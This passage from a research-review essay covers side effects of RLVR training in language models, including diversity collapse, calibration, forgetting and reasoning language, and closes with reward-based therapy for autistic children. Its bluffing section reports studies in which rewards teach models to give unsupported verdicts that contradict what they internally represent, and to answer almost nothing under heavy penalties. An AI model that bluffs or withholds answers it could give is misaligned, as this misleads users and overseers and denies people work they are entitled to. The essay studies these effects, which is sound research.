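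During training, the share of problems the model answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%, so it spent more and more of its training on problems it had nearly mastered. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average pass@1 on two collections of harder problems, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

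An average can hide both gains and losses, so the researchers also followed individual problems. They used 976 problems from three benchmarks and counted a problem as solvable if at least one of 256 answers was right. The base model failed on 265. By the end of training, the model could solve 38 of those 265, but it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 that the base model could solve.

Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. An unchanged model tested twice would also seem to gain a few problems and lose about as many. If a model solves a problem once in 512 tries, there is an even chance that the success falls in the second 256. If it solves the problem five times, the chance that all five successes fall in the second half is about 3%. Of the 152 lost problems, 32 had at least five successes beforehand, while only 3 of the 38 gained problems had at least five afterwards. There were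 also four times as many losses as gains. The losses are therefore well established, and the gains are less so.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence for the gains. When the researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks. Training only on problems the model often solved tended to lower pass@256. A problem with eight failures has no effect under GRPO, but in this experiment each wrong answer counted as −1. Training therefore made those wrong answers less likely and left more probability for all other answers, including any correct ones the model had not yet found.

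### Remedies for diversity collapse

This analysis led to a remedy called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which gives most weight to the problems where there is most to gain. Yuan and colleagues start from the slope of the pass@k formula,

k(1 − p)^(k−1),

which measures how much pass@k would rise if the success rate p rose slightly. Since nobody knows p, they assume that every value was equally likely beforehand, update that assumption with the number of successes in eight, and take the average slope. For k = 16 this gives a weight of 6.0 to a problem with no successes, 2.1 to one with a single success, 0.7 for two and 0.2 for three. Problems with four or more get no training at all on that round.

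The table compares BBG with GRPO on 500 fairly standard mathematics problems and 30 much harder ones from the 2025 competition.

| | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| BBG | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

BBG lost a point or two of pass@1 but kept the base model's coverage. The ten-point gain on the competition problems amounts to only three problems, from a single training run. On OlympiadBench, which has 675 problems, BBG exactly matched the base model at pass@256. It seems better at preventing losses than at adding abilities. Part of its advantage over GRPO comes from a separate technique, which gives correct answers less than a third of their usual weight.

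Stopping training early is simpler and gives some of the same benefit. When training used that reduced weight for correct answers, pass@256 on MinervaMath was 79.4% after five of the 20 passes and 77.9% at the end, compared with 80.9% for the base model. However, pass@1 was about 3 points lower after five passes than at the end.

Other researchers change the objective to reward a set of answers together instead of each answer separately. Yuan and colleagues mention several such methods, including the pass@k policy optimisation of Christian Walder and Deep Tejas Karkhanis. In the simplest version, a set of k answers gets a reward of 1 if any of them is right. The expected reward is then pass@k, and training on it multiplies the usual update for each problem by the same slope, k(1 − p)^(k−1).

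In the example with answers A and B, p is 0.90, and for k = 8 the multiplier is 8 × 0.1^7, or less than one millionth. Training on that problem would therefore have almost no effect, and B would keep its 10%. But this objective adds no reward for including B, since eight copies of A earn exactly as much as a mixture of A and B. A lag schedule rewards variation directly, because a pigeon earns food only for a sequence that differs from its recent ones.

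*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) proposes an explanation for how a model can completely lose the ability to solve a problem, which the example with A and B could not explain. If the base model solves a problem on 1% of its tries, a group of eight answers contains no success 92% of the time, and GRPO then learns nothing from that problem. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the parameters that all the answers share, so the rare correct solution can disappear before training ever rewards it. If this explanation is right, the losses should fall mainly on problems that the base model rarely solves, as they do in Zhou's results.

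Zhou's remedy is to find the problems that the base model fails in all eight tries and replace the reward on them with a penalty for moving away from the base model. In a set of 3,000 problems, this reduced the number of rarely solved problems lost in training from an average of 654 to 91. But Zhou's main benchmark figures for the base model and one of the GRPO runs match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, so they aren't independent evidence that pass@256 falls. Zhou also reports a single run in which a penalty on all problems, 35 times as strong as the one Yue and colleagues tried, preserved some coverage but slightly lowered pass@1.

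BBG concentrates training on the hardest problems, those with no successes, while Zhou's method does not apply the reward to them. Both remedies can work if most of the damage comes from training on easier problems, since BBG cuts out much of that training and Zhou's method keeps the model's behavior on the hard problems stable while it continues. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly, and both sets of experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and mathematics.

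### What pass@k leaves out

So far the evidence of diversity collapse has been falling pass@k, which measures success but not how varied the correct answers are. If answer B disappeared from the example and A's probability rose to 0.90, pass@k would not change at any k.

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) show in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that this matters in practice. They trained the same small model (1.5 billion parameters) on primary-school arithmetic problems in two ways, GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In the second, the model answered each question eight times and then learned to imitate the shortest of its correct answers. The researchers then drew 32 answers to each of 100 new problems.

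| | GRPO | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Pass@32 | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| Change in number of different final answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| Share of distinct three-word phrases in correct solutions | 0.44 | 0.51 |

Pass@32 does not show that the two training methods moved the variety of answers in opposite directions. Most of the difference in the number of different final answers arises because each problem has only one right answer, so a more accurate model produces fewer wrong ones. The difference in phrasing is stronger evidence because it concerns only correct solutions, and it remained when the researchers cut all the solutions to the same length. However, differently worded solutions can still solve a problem the same way, and this comparison rests on two training runs for each training method.

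GRPO doesn't always reduce variety. Rath and colleagues cite work by Jeonghye Kim and colleagues in which GRPO increased the randomness of word choice in two larger models that had already learned to reason from a stronger one. They also describe a measure by Doyeon Lee and colleagues that groups correct solutions by meaning and gives credit for each group a model can reach. This measure comes closer to what people usually mean by variety, although its results depend on how different solutions are distinguished.

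A fall in pass@256 is good evidence that a model has become less likely to solve some problems, but a stable pass@256 is not evidence that the model has kept its variety of methods. For example, BBG might preserve the number of problems a model can solve but leave it with only one method for each.

### Tasks with tools, and abilities that another prompt reveals

Mathematics may be a special case, because a base model has seen a lot of it in pretraining. It has probably seen far fewer examples of using software tools over many turns, so post-training might add more there. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and the finished version its developer released. The models came from four families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, and had 3 to 35 billion parameters.

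On WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model has to find and buy a suitable product, Gemma-4-31B changed as follows over 128 tries at each task:

| | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0% | 26% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44% |

The finished model was far more dependable on a quarter of the tasks but never succeeded on almost half. Similar trade-offs appeared in most of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark, and were usually worse for larger models. On WebShop, the largest Gemma base model overtook its finished version after about three tries, while the smallest did not do so within 128.

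Developers don't fully disclose how they train such models, and they usually combine reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show that reward caused the losses. Oh and colleagues, however, applied reinforcement learning alone in two environments and found the same kind of trade-off. They reduced the trade-off by raising the sampling temperature on tasks that were hard for the model and lowering it on easy ones, which improved both single-try accuracy and the number of tasks solved over many tries.

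The researchers' most useful finding about hidden abilities is that much of the base models' apparent inability to use tools was a failure to use the expected format. On a benchmark that requires a series of tool calls, eight base models solved an average of 15% of the tasks within 32 tries. When the researchers added simple instructions and a more forgiving way of reading the models' tool calls, the average rose to 49% without further training.

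The same additions made the finished models worse, so the researchers tested each model under the conditions that suited it. That is reasonable, but it means that "never solved" applies only to one particular set-up. The researchers also switched off the finished models' extended reasoning in the main test to make the models easier to compare. Gemma might be able to solve some of the 44% of tasks it never solved if it were used as its developer intended.

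### The case that RLVR adds new abilities

The opposing view is that RLVR can take a model beyond its base model if training continues for long enough on suitable problems. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue for prolonged training in *ProRL: Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language Models* (2025). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum, in which the choice or order of training problems helps the model solve harder ones. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox: How Reinforcement Learning Constrains Language Models* (2025) argues against expansion.

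The argument for longer training is that practice on easier problems can help a model learn harder ones. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 tries, which is too rarely for training to have much to reinforce. If practice on easier problems strengthens some of the same steps and raises the success rate to 1 in 100, about 47% of groups of 64 answers will contain at least one correct answer, and the model can start to learn from the hard problem directly. Each level of difficulty makes the next one accessible, as long as training continues and the supply of harder problems doesn't run out.

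Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested when this can work, using tasks simple enough to control completely. The models had to transform a five-digit number with two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds three to the first digit and drops any ten, so 82134 becomes 12134. Qu taught small models each operation separately, then asked them to perform two to four operations in a row. The table shows the results for one of these models, Qwen3-1.7B, which then received GRPO training that rewarded only complete solutions.

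| Worked examples of combined operations before GRPO | Pass@1 before and after GRPO | Pass@64 before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

Without examples, the model could do each operation perfectly but never combined them correctly, so there were no correct answers to reward. With 100 examples it succeeded occasionally, and GRPO then raised pass@64 as well as pass@1. This increase in coverage contradicts the idea that RLVR always trades coverage for reliability. In the last row, most of the improvement was in pass@1 because pass@64 had little room to rise.

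Qu describes related findings by other groups. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions and withheld all examples of applying one to the other's output. Reinforcement learning taught the models to combine the functions, and this skill carried over to other settings. Rachit Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining and found that it could raise pass@k at high k, whereas doing supervised fine-tuning first, as is usual, made the models' answers less varied.

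In mathematics, pass@256 fell further the longer training went on, which seems to point the other way, but the longer runs repeated the same problems. Yue and colleagues used 128 problems at each of 450 steps, drawn from a set of 2,000, so each problem came up about 29 times. Suqin Yuan and colleagues went through their problem set 20 times. These results are a good reason not to drill a model on a small set of problems that it has largely mastered. They are much weaker evidence about long training on a large supply of gradually harder problems, where the argument is strongest.

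Reward therefore seems able to take a model past the base model's pass@256. The evidence suggests that it can build new abilities out of existing ones when the model succeeds at least occasionally, and that the same training can make other abilities rarer when nothing protects them.

### Rare, hidden or gone

When a trained model fails on a problem that its base model could solve, the solution may have become too rare to appear in the samples drawn. Or it may still be available with a different prompt or setting, or be gone, meaning that no practical number of tries and no reasonable prompt would produce it.

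More samples can reveal a rare solution, but no number of failures can prove that a model has none. After 256 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In Qu's experiment, another model, Gemma-3-1B, solved none of 150 test problems in 64 tries each before GRPO, yet GRPO raised its pass@1 to 48%. Training records showed that before GRPO the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, which was enough for the reward to start improving it.

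For an even chance of at least one success, a model needs about 69 tries if its success rate is 1% and about 6,900 if the rate is 0.01%. At the lower rate, someone limited to 256 tries has lost the solution for practical purposes, even if the model could eventually produce it. Repeated sampling also helps only if there is a way to recognise the right answer.

Changing the prompt can reveal abilities that more sampling would miss or find only slowly. Qu trained some of the models on the second operation only as part of longer problems. These models failed almost every time when asked to perform the operation alone, yet performed it correctly in some of their complete solutions. Someone who tested only the separate skill would have concluded that they lacked it. The mice, by contrast, had the separate skill but failed to use it in the full task, so an observer who watched only the rewarded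 trials would have concluded that they lacked it.

Most of the coverage studies used a single prompt for each model. Yue and colleagues gave the trained models and their base models the prompt from training, and varied the temperature but not the wording. Suqin Yuan and colleagues loosened the rule for reading answers to accept a correct boxed answer anywhere in a response, and the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. So part of what RLVR appears to teach at first may be where to put the answer.

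The studies show that many solutions become much rarer and that extra randomness alone doesn't bring them all back, but not that any particular solution is gone. To test whether one is, a researcher could take the problems the model stopped solving after training, try a range of prompts on each, and see how far the success rate recovers. A low rate under every prompt would be much stronger evidence of loss than a failure under one.

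The number of tries available may matter more than this distinction to someone choosing a model. A shopping assistant gets one chance to buy the right thing, so the finished model is usually the better choice. Oh and colleagues suggest that a base model may serve better in scientific research, where a user can make many attempts, has a reliable way to check them, and needs only one to succeed.

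## Whether reward, or further training of any kind, causes language models' side effects

Most of the evidence that RLVR makes some solutions rarer comes from comparing a trained model with its base model. But the trained model has also gone over a limited set of questions many times, with an algorithm adjusting its parameters at every step, and either of these could also weaken an ability. To attribute the loss to the reward, a researcher needs to give another copy of the base model the same questions and the same amount of training without the reward. Steele and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by including students whose rewards did not depend on what they pressed.

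The usual control is supervised fine-tuning on the same questions. This removes the reward but also changes where the answers come from, because the model now imitates solutions that usually come from a stronger model. In a closer control, the model still samples its own answers but receives random rewards.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Training that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else should discourage a model from admitting ignorance. A guess with probability p of being right receives an average reward of p, while "I don't know" always receives 0, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever p is above zero.

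A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs λ and "I don't know" still earns 0, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. This threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two methods that use such penalties. TruthRL sets the penalty at 1, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each of several penalties.

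GRPO uses these rewards to make each answer more or less likely, depending on how its reward compares with the group's average. For example, a group of eight answers to a question might include two right ones, four wrong ones and two that say "I don't know".

| Answer | Reward minus average, no penalty | Reward minus average, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.75 | +1.25 |
| Wrong | −0.25 | −0.75 |
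| "I don't know" | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. Adding the penalty makes training encourage "I don't know", because the model is right on only a third of its attempts.

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from questions it never gets right, so only the questions it sometimes gets right train it not to admit ignorance. This training affects its responses to the questions it never gets right only because the same parameters produce all the answers. The arithmetic therefore predicts the direction of the effect but not how far it spreads.

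A right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on how confident the model is. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through GRPO training on mathematics. The model's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became overconfident in wrong answers too. This is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't show whether other training would have had the same effect.

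### Supervised training also reduces refusals

In the position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call such side effects a "tax" on RLVR, though not one unique to it. They compared ordinary instruction-following models on factual questions with reasoning models trained by either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

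| | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, supervised | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, supervised | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |

The reasoning models left very few questions unanswered, whether they had learned to reason through reward or supervised training. They were no more accurate than the ordinary models on questions both had attempted, and their calibration was worse. At 32 billion parameters, the supervised model was worse calibrated than the reward-trained one. So a model can stop abstaining when it doesn't know the answer, even if its own training used no reward.

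This doesn't rule out reward as the cause, however. The supervised models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been trained with reinforcement learning and seldom declined to answer. Reward may have made R1 less likely to decline questions it couldn't answer, and the supervised models may have picked this up by imitating it. The comparison also uses finished models, and the paper's main text doesn't show that they were trained on the same data or for the same length of time.

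R1 is also an exception on calibration. It left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for the earlier DeepSeek-V3, but its calibration error was lower (0.317 against 0.496) and it was more accurate on shared questions. A model that guesses more is therefore not always worse calibrated.

Tu and colleagues did not test different rewards, because this would have required more training runs, but other researchers have. *SAVOR* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, with a reward that included a calibration term. Removing this term raised the calibration error from 0.085 to 0.268 and left accuracy about the same. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), a reward for correctness alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of factual questions from 19% to 31%. With a calibration term added, accuracy rose only to 27%, but the model was more confident in a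 right answer than in a wrong one 91% of the time, up from 81%.

These experiments show that a trainer can protect calibration by measuring it, though this sometimes lowers accuracy. They don't show that a correctness reward harms calibration more than the same amount of imitation training would.

### When a reward teaches a model to bluff

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) predicted when RLVR would teach a model to bluff, then trained small models on both sides of the predicted threshold. In one task, a model classifies a short Python program as correct or buggy. A buggy program might use n − 2 instead of n − 1 to compute the nth term of an arithmetic progression. If the model answers "buggy", it must also give an input on which the program fails, and the checker runs the program on that input. The model gives no evidence for an answer of "correct".

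The reward is b for "correct", whether or not the program is, and r for "buggy" with an input that works. "Buggy" with an input that doesn't work earns nothing. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. If the model finds a working input on a fraction p of its attempts, an honest attempt earns pr on average. Honesty should therefore survive when

pr / b > 1.

One of the code models started with p = 0.735. If both rewards are 1, an honest attempt earns 0.735 on average and a bluff earns 1, so training will probably teach the model to bluff. To prevent this, r has to be above about 1.36.

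Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions. Four used logic puzzles about whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, two used code, and one used grade-school mathematics with a reward for saying "I don't know". They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant test items. No run above the threshold collapsed. In six conditions they found both a ratio at which every run collapsed and one at which none did. The interval between these ratios contained 1 in four conditions and lay just below it in two. Some intervals were wide, such as 0.95 to 2.00 for both code models, and most were based on one or two runs at each end. The results therefore support the rule more strongly as a way of avoiding bluffing than as an exact threshold.

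Runs just below the threshold can recover because practice improves the model's honest attempts. On one set of logic puzzles, where the ratio started at 0.95, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. This raised the ratio above 1, and all four runs became mostly honest again.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested what the checker contributed by comparing it with a control they call a lottery, which rewarded honest verdicts at random. The lottery gave the same average reward as the checker at the start of training, but no more for valid evidence than for invalid evidence. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the checker runs survived, two collapsed and two were undecided, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. The models had the same starting point and the same task, so the difference came from whether the reward depended on good evidence. This is much stronger evidence about cause than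 a comparison of finished models.

The reward was deliberately faulty, since it gave credit for an unsupported claim. But real software tests miss bugs too, and the mathematics condition used an ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. At first, 70% of the model's answers were right, so the rule predicts that a penalty above about 2.3 will make it say "I don't know". In practice, it kept answering with a penalty of about 3 but learned to answer almost nothing with a penalty of about 9. So a penalty meant to stop guessing can also stop a model from giving correct answers.

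Rewarding the models too heavily for finding bugs caused a similar problem in the code task. When the ratio was 3, the two models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct after training, down from 80% and 74% before.

The models that learned to bluff on the easier logic puzzles still represented internally whether a conclusion followed from the facts, although their answers no longer reflected it. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to predict whether each conclusion followed. After the collapse, the same classifier still ranked puzzles whose conclusions followed above those whose conclusions didn't in 92% to 99% of pairs.

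### Which kind of training forgets more

Reward-based training might also weaken abilities unrelated to the task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, giving both methods the same questions. They then tested its earlier abilities, such as following instructions, writing code and answering general-knowledge questions. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the earlier abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them substantially.

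Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct solutions and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. They illustrated this with a small image classifier that is given a handwritten digit and must output any even digit if the image shows an even one, or any odd digit if it shows an odd one. Suppose that, given a 4, the model initially has a 50% chance of outputting "4", a 10% chance of outputting "8" and a 40% chance of outputting an odd digit. Reward reinforces the even digits that the model already outputs, so the model might end up always outputting "4". But a supervised dataset could label every even digit "8", which would train the model to output "8" instead. Both solutions are correct, but the divergence D from the starting model is about 0.7 for the first and 2.3 for the second.

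This kind of divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit task, regardless of training method, and 71% in the language models. A version of reinforcement learning that used only the model's correct answers also kept the model close to its starting point. Training on wrong answers as well therefore can't be the main reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, though other researchers had suggested it was.

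Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether supervised training could do as well with better examples. For the digit task, they worked out the correct labels closest to the starting model's own answers. Training on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the answers of a model already trained with reinforcement learning also caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So reinforcement learning seems to protect old abilities because the model trains on its own answers, which change it less, and not because of the reward itself.

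Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B, both only on mathematics problems. The supervised version imitated a larger model's solutions, and the other received rewards for correct final answers.

| Test | Base model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
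| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Spotting made-up claims | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Both the supervised version and the version trained with a reward improved greatly at mathematics and planning, but only the supervised one got worse at programming and following instructions. Training on mathematics therefore doesn't have to cause these losses, though a researcher who had looked only at the supervised model might have blamed it for them.

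*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a re-test on the same mathematics data, using Qwen3-14B and a second model, Gemma-3-12B, with more mixed results. Reinforcement learning improved mathematics in both models, but on many other tasks they changed in opposite directions. Supervised training still caused broader forgetting. After it, Gemma got worse on everything outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some tests of knowledge and planning and beat the reward-trained versions on one hard science test. The example solutions used in supervised training came from a larger Qwen model, so they probably suited Qwen better than Gemma.

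Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model forget by changing which strategies it prefers. For instance, training on mathematics problems might reward working through a formula and make the model less likely to try an exhaustive search on a puzzle that needs one. They found that across 16 answers to each of 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that the loss of strategies made the model worse at other tasks.

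The starting model matters in other studies too. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning caused a negligible loss of instruction-following in models that had already learned to reason by imitating R1. Imitation of this kind caused the damage in Huan and colleagues' experiment, so these models may have had less instruction-following ability left to lose.

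Theoretical work offers two more reasons why supervised training might cause forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model with one old behaviour and one new one. If the training examples show only the new behaviour, the model imitates them best by dropping the old one completely. If a fifth of the examples show the old behaviour, the best imitation keeps it a fifth of the time. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) argues that a supervised model also copies the style of its examples, which can disturb what it knows even when every example is correct. Both analyses are much simpler than a real language model, but both suggest that the choice of examples can do harm without any reward.

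The order of examples in reinforcement learning can cause a model to forget. Under GRPO, a problem that the model always solves stops affecting training, so training shifts towards other problems even though the question set stays the same. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of order from that of the reward. They saved the successful answers from a reinforcement-learning run and trained two fresh copies of the base model to imitate them, one in the original order and the other in a random order.

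Forgetting here means the gap between a model's best success rate so far on each problem and its current one. In all six combinations of model and subject, the original order caused more forgetting than the shuffled order. The largest difference was in programming with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where the average gap was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one. The shuffled order also gave a higher pass@64 in five of the six cases.

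Both copies imitated the same answers, so the order alone caused the difference. The second stage used no reward, but an earlier reward had helped produce the harmful order. Mixing old successes back into training reduced the forgetting in all six cases. This also worked during reinforcement learning, where a trainer can't shuffle answers that the model hasn't produced yet.

### What happens when the reward is random

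Training on random rewards tests how much of a change depends on what the reward measures. A reward set by coin toss carries no information about which answers are right, but training on it still makes some sampled answers more likely and others less likely. If an ability improves or declines under random rewards, what the reward measures can't be the cause.

Some models do improve. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the same answers with the same random rewards, and repeated this 16 times. Neither version had been through reward-based training before. One was saved at the end of general pretraining, and the other slightly later, after the developers had begun to use more high-quality and task-focused text.

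| Version | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of general pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Slightly later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

These results are for answers that the later version produced. With the earlier version's answers, the later version reached 80% in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average. The best runs therefore greatly overstate how much random rewards usually help.

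In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They conclude that such training can bring out abilities the model already has, provided the prompt calls for them. A large gain after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the model learned something from the reward, unless a control model trained with random rewards gained much less.

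*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that random rewards can help on a narrow set of mathematics problems if the model already tends to answer correctly. On a broad mix of prompts, they make the model's output more random and its abilities worse. Repeated updates with no useful information can therefore cause a decline after reinforcement learning, so the decline need not come from what the reward left out.

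### Which language a model reasons in

Language consistency, or reasoning in the same language as the question, is a good example of a capacity that a check of the final answer doesn't measure. A model that reasons better in English can get more reward by switching to English. In *Think Natively* (2025), Xue Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero in a fairly small model. Adding a consistency term to the reward restored it without reducing accuracy.

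Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), who cite this result in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tested whether the same thing would happen to a larger model that had learned to reason in Greek. The base model, Qwen3.6-35B, never reasoned in Greek, even when the question was in Greek. After supervised fine-tuning, it reasoned in Greek on 98% of Greek questions, but it left out the requested answer line on 24% of them. It also often ignored an instruction to reason in English about a Greek question.

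They then applied GRPO with four different rewards, using the same 2,000 prompts and the same number of steps. The basic reward covered correctness, the answer line and finishing within the length limit. The table shows the results on Greek questions.

| Training | Reasons in Greek | Leaves out the answer line | Obeys "reason in English" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 98.0% | 24.1% | 44.8% |
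| + random reward | 98.1% | 22.1% | 44.1% |
| + basic reward | 98.2% | 2.5% | 48.8% |
| + basic reward and language consistency | 98.0% | 5.6% | 45.9% |
| + both of these and obeying the instruction | 98.3% | 2.8% | 53.9% |

The random reward changed almost nothing, so the improvement in the answer line came from what the other rewards measured. The model kept reasoning in Greek under the basic reward, even though that reward didn't depend on the language of the reasoning. This result differs from the earlier collapse, but the training was short, used one run per reward, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. A longer run, or one that changes the whole model, might still make the model stop reasoning in Greek.

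Accuracy rose from 73.7% to about 77% with each of the three informative rewards, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos don't count this as a gain. They had earlier done the same supervised training run three times, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the order of the data. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Anyone who saw only the first two could have mistaken a chance difference for a side effect of training.

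They also found that one apparent loss came from the test. All 12 of their fine-tuned models seemed to have become about 3 points worse at commonsense questions. When the researchers asked for only the letter of the answer, the models showed a gain of 1.7 points instead.

The clearest harm from supervised training here was to the model's ability to switch languages on request. An earlier version of the model was trained on reasoning examples that were all in Greek. When told to reason in English about 1,000 Greek questions, it never did, although it still reasoned in English when the question was in English. Adding English questions with English reasoning to the examples raised compliance to 44.8%, and a reward for obeying the instruction raised it further to 53.9%.

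## Whether reward-based teaching of autistic children carries over outside the lesson

Kirouane and Petrocheilos could train copies of one language model with different rewards and compare the results. Researchers studying the effects of reward-based therapy on autistic children cannot do this with a child, so they have to compare one group of children with another, and they often rely on parents and teachers to judge whether the therapy worked.

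Carry-over is hard to judge but matters a great deal, because a therapist who teaches a child to ask for a drink wants the child to be able to do it outside the clinic.

### How a discrete trial works

The classic form of ABA for autistic children is discrete-trial teaching. The therapist splits a skill into small parts and practises each part in short, separate rounds. To teach the word "cup", a therapist might put a cup and a shoe on a table and go through these steps:

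1. The therapist gives an instruction, such as "Touch the cup."
2. The child responds. In early trials the therapist may help, for example by pointing at the cup, and then gradually stop helping.
3. If the child touches the cup, the therapist immediately gives a reward, such as praise, a sticker or a bite of biscuit.
4. The therapist pauses for a few seconds, notes the result and moves the objects before the next trial.

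The pause between trials makes it easier for the child to tell which action earned the reward. Short trials also allow plenty of practice. At three a minute, a child can try 30 times in ten minutes, probably more often than anyone asks for a cup at home in a week. The record of right and wrong answers helps the therapist decide when to make the task harder or try something else.

According to *Naturalistic Developmental Behavioral Interventions*, a 2015 consensus paper by Laura Schreibman and colleagues, many people before the early 1960s believed that autistic children were unlikely to respond to any treatment. Charles Ferster and Marian DeMyer then showed that these children could learn new skills through reward, and other researchers later used rewards to teach them language, play, self-care and schoolwork.

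A child can earn rewards in the cup lesson without learning what "cup" means, perhaps by always touching the blue object or the one the therapist glances at. Behaviour analysts know this. According to *Project AIM* (Sandbank, Bottema-Beutel and colleagues, 2020), therapists usually start one-to-one in a clinic and gradually introduce other children and ordinary classrooms as the child progresses.

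### What happened after the therapy ended

Ivar Lovaas, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, did more than anyone to develop this kind of therapy. In 1973 he, Robert Koegel and two other colleagues reported on 20 autistic children, all of whom improved during treatment. The children spoke and played more appropriately and spent less time echoing other people's words or repeating movements.

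One to four years later, the children whose parents had learned to carry out the therapy had continued to improve, while those who had gone into institutions had regressed. When the therapists briefly resumed treating the children in institutions, the earlier gains temporarily returned.

This suggests that the children in institutions had largely stopped using their skills rather than lost them altogether. A behaviour analyst would see this as ordinary extinction, and Stokes and Baer later advised therapists to plan for the problem. But Lovaas and his colleagues had not randomly assigned children to homes or institutions. Families who kept a child at home may have differed in other ways, and life in an institution might have set back any child, however they were taught.

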